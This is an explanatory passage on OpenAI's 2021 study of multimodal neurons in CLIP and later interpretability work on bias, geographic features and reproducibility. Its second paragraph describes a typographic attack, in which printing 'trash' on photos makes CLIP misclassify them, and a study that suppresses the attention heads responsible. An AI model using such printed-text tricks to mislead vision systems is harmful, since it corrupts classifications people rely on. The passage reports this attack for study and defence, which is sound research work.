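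Goh and colleagues worry about biases that few people think to check, such as CLIP treating someone differently because a child's drawing is visible in the background. Using the text search and the pictures together could help find them. One neuron responds to children, toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom" and "dad". A search for "parent" might return it in seconds, and its pictures and examples could then show that it also responds to drawings. The search alone would not be enough, because it only returns the neuron for an association the user already has in mind, and someone still has to look at what else activates it.

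Because CLIP responds to printed words, writing in a picture can also change how it classifies the picture. Goh and colleagues added the word "trash" to 1,000 ImageNet photographs in eight places, changing about 7.6% of the pixels, and a linear probe on RN50x4 then classified 95.4% of them as waste containers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced the same weakness in five CLIP vision transformers to particular attention heads. Reducing those heads' attention to the image patches improved accuracy on such pictures by up to 46.9%, while lowering accuracy on ordinary ones by at most about 1%.

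### Do the findings hold for other CLIP models?

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined. An earlier version, which had learned to predict the text of captions instead of matching captions with images, seemed to have similar features. Learning from captions may therefore matter more than the exact training objective. But individual neurons varied between models. Some models had no neuron for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it in a Europe neuron, though every model had an Australia neuron.

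The best later evidence on geographic regions comes from Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on CLIP's ViT-B/16. One feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German team uniforms and Oktoberfest.

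Stevens and colleagues then looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The closest match activated for their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. They conclude that learning from language gives CLIP its cultural knowledge. This fits the 2021 findings, but the two models also learned from different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Their examples are places, flags, clothes and celebrations, which don't show whether these features also respond to a country's printed name.

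Some evidence also suggests that CLIP's vision transformers contain abstract neurons. Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons for death and music, which Kazemi and colleagues cite as evidence that CLIP's features follow meaning more than appearance. None of these later studies repeats the count of interpretable neurons or the blind labelling, so the 76% figure and the detailed results for the Trump and Africa neurons still come only from the 2021 work.

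Other researchers can check part of that work. OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and added synthesised pictures, dataset examples and matching texts for all its neurons to *Microscope*, which began as a catalogue of older image networks. Each neuron has its own link, so readers can examine a claim about it in seconds. Generating the pictures themselves can take hundreds of hours of computing for a whole network. In August 2026, the page announcing the catalogue didn't say it had closed, but the catalogue itself may no longer work.

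OpenAI released code for reproducing some of the article's diagrams. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the code's last update as 21 March 2021. Anyone can still use the public weights to synthesise new pictures or repeat the text search. Repeating the conditional probability plots exactly would also require the validation images, which come from the same unreleased collection as CLIP's training data.
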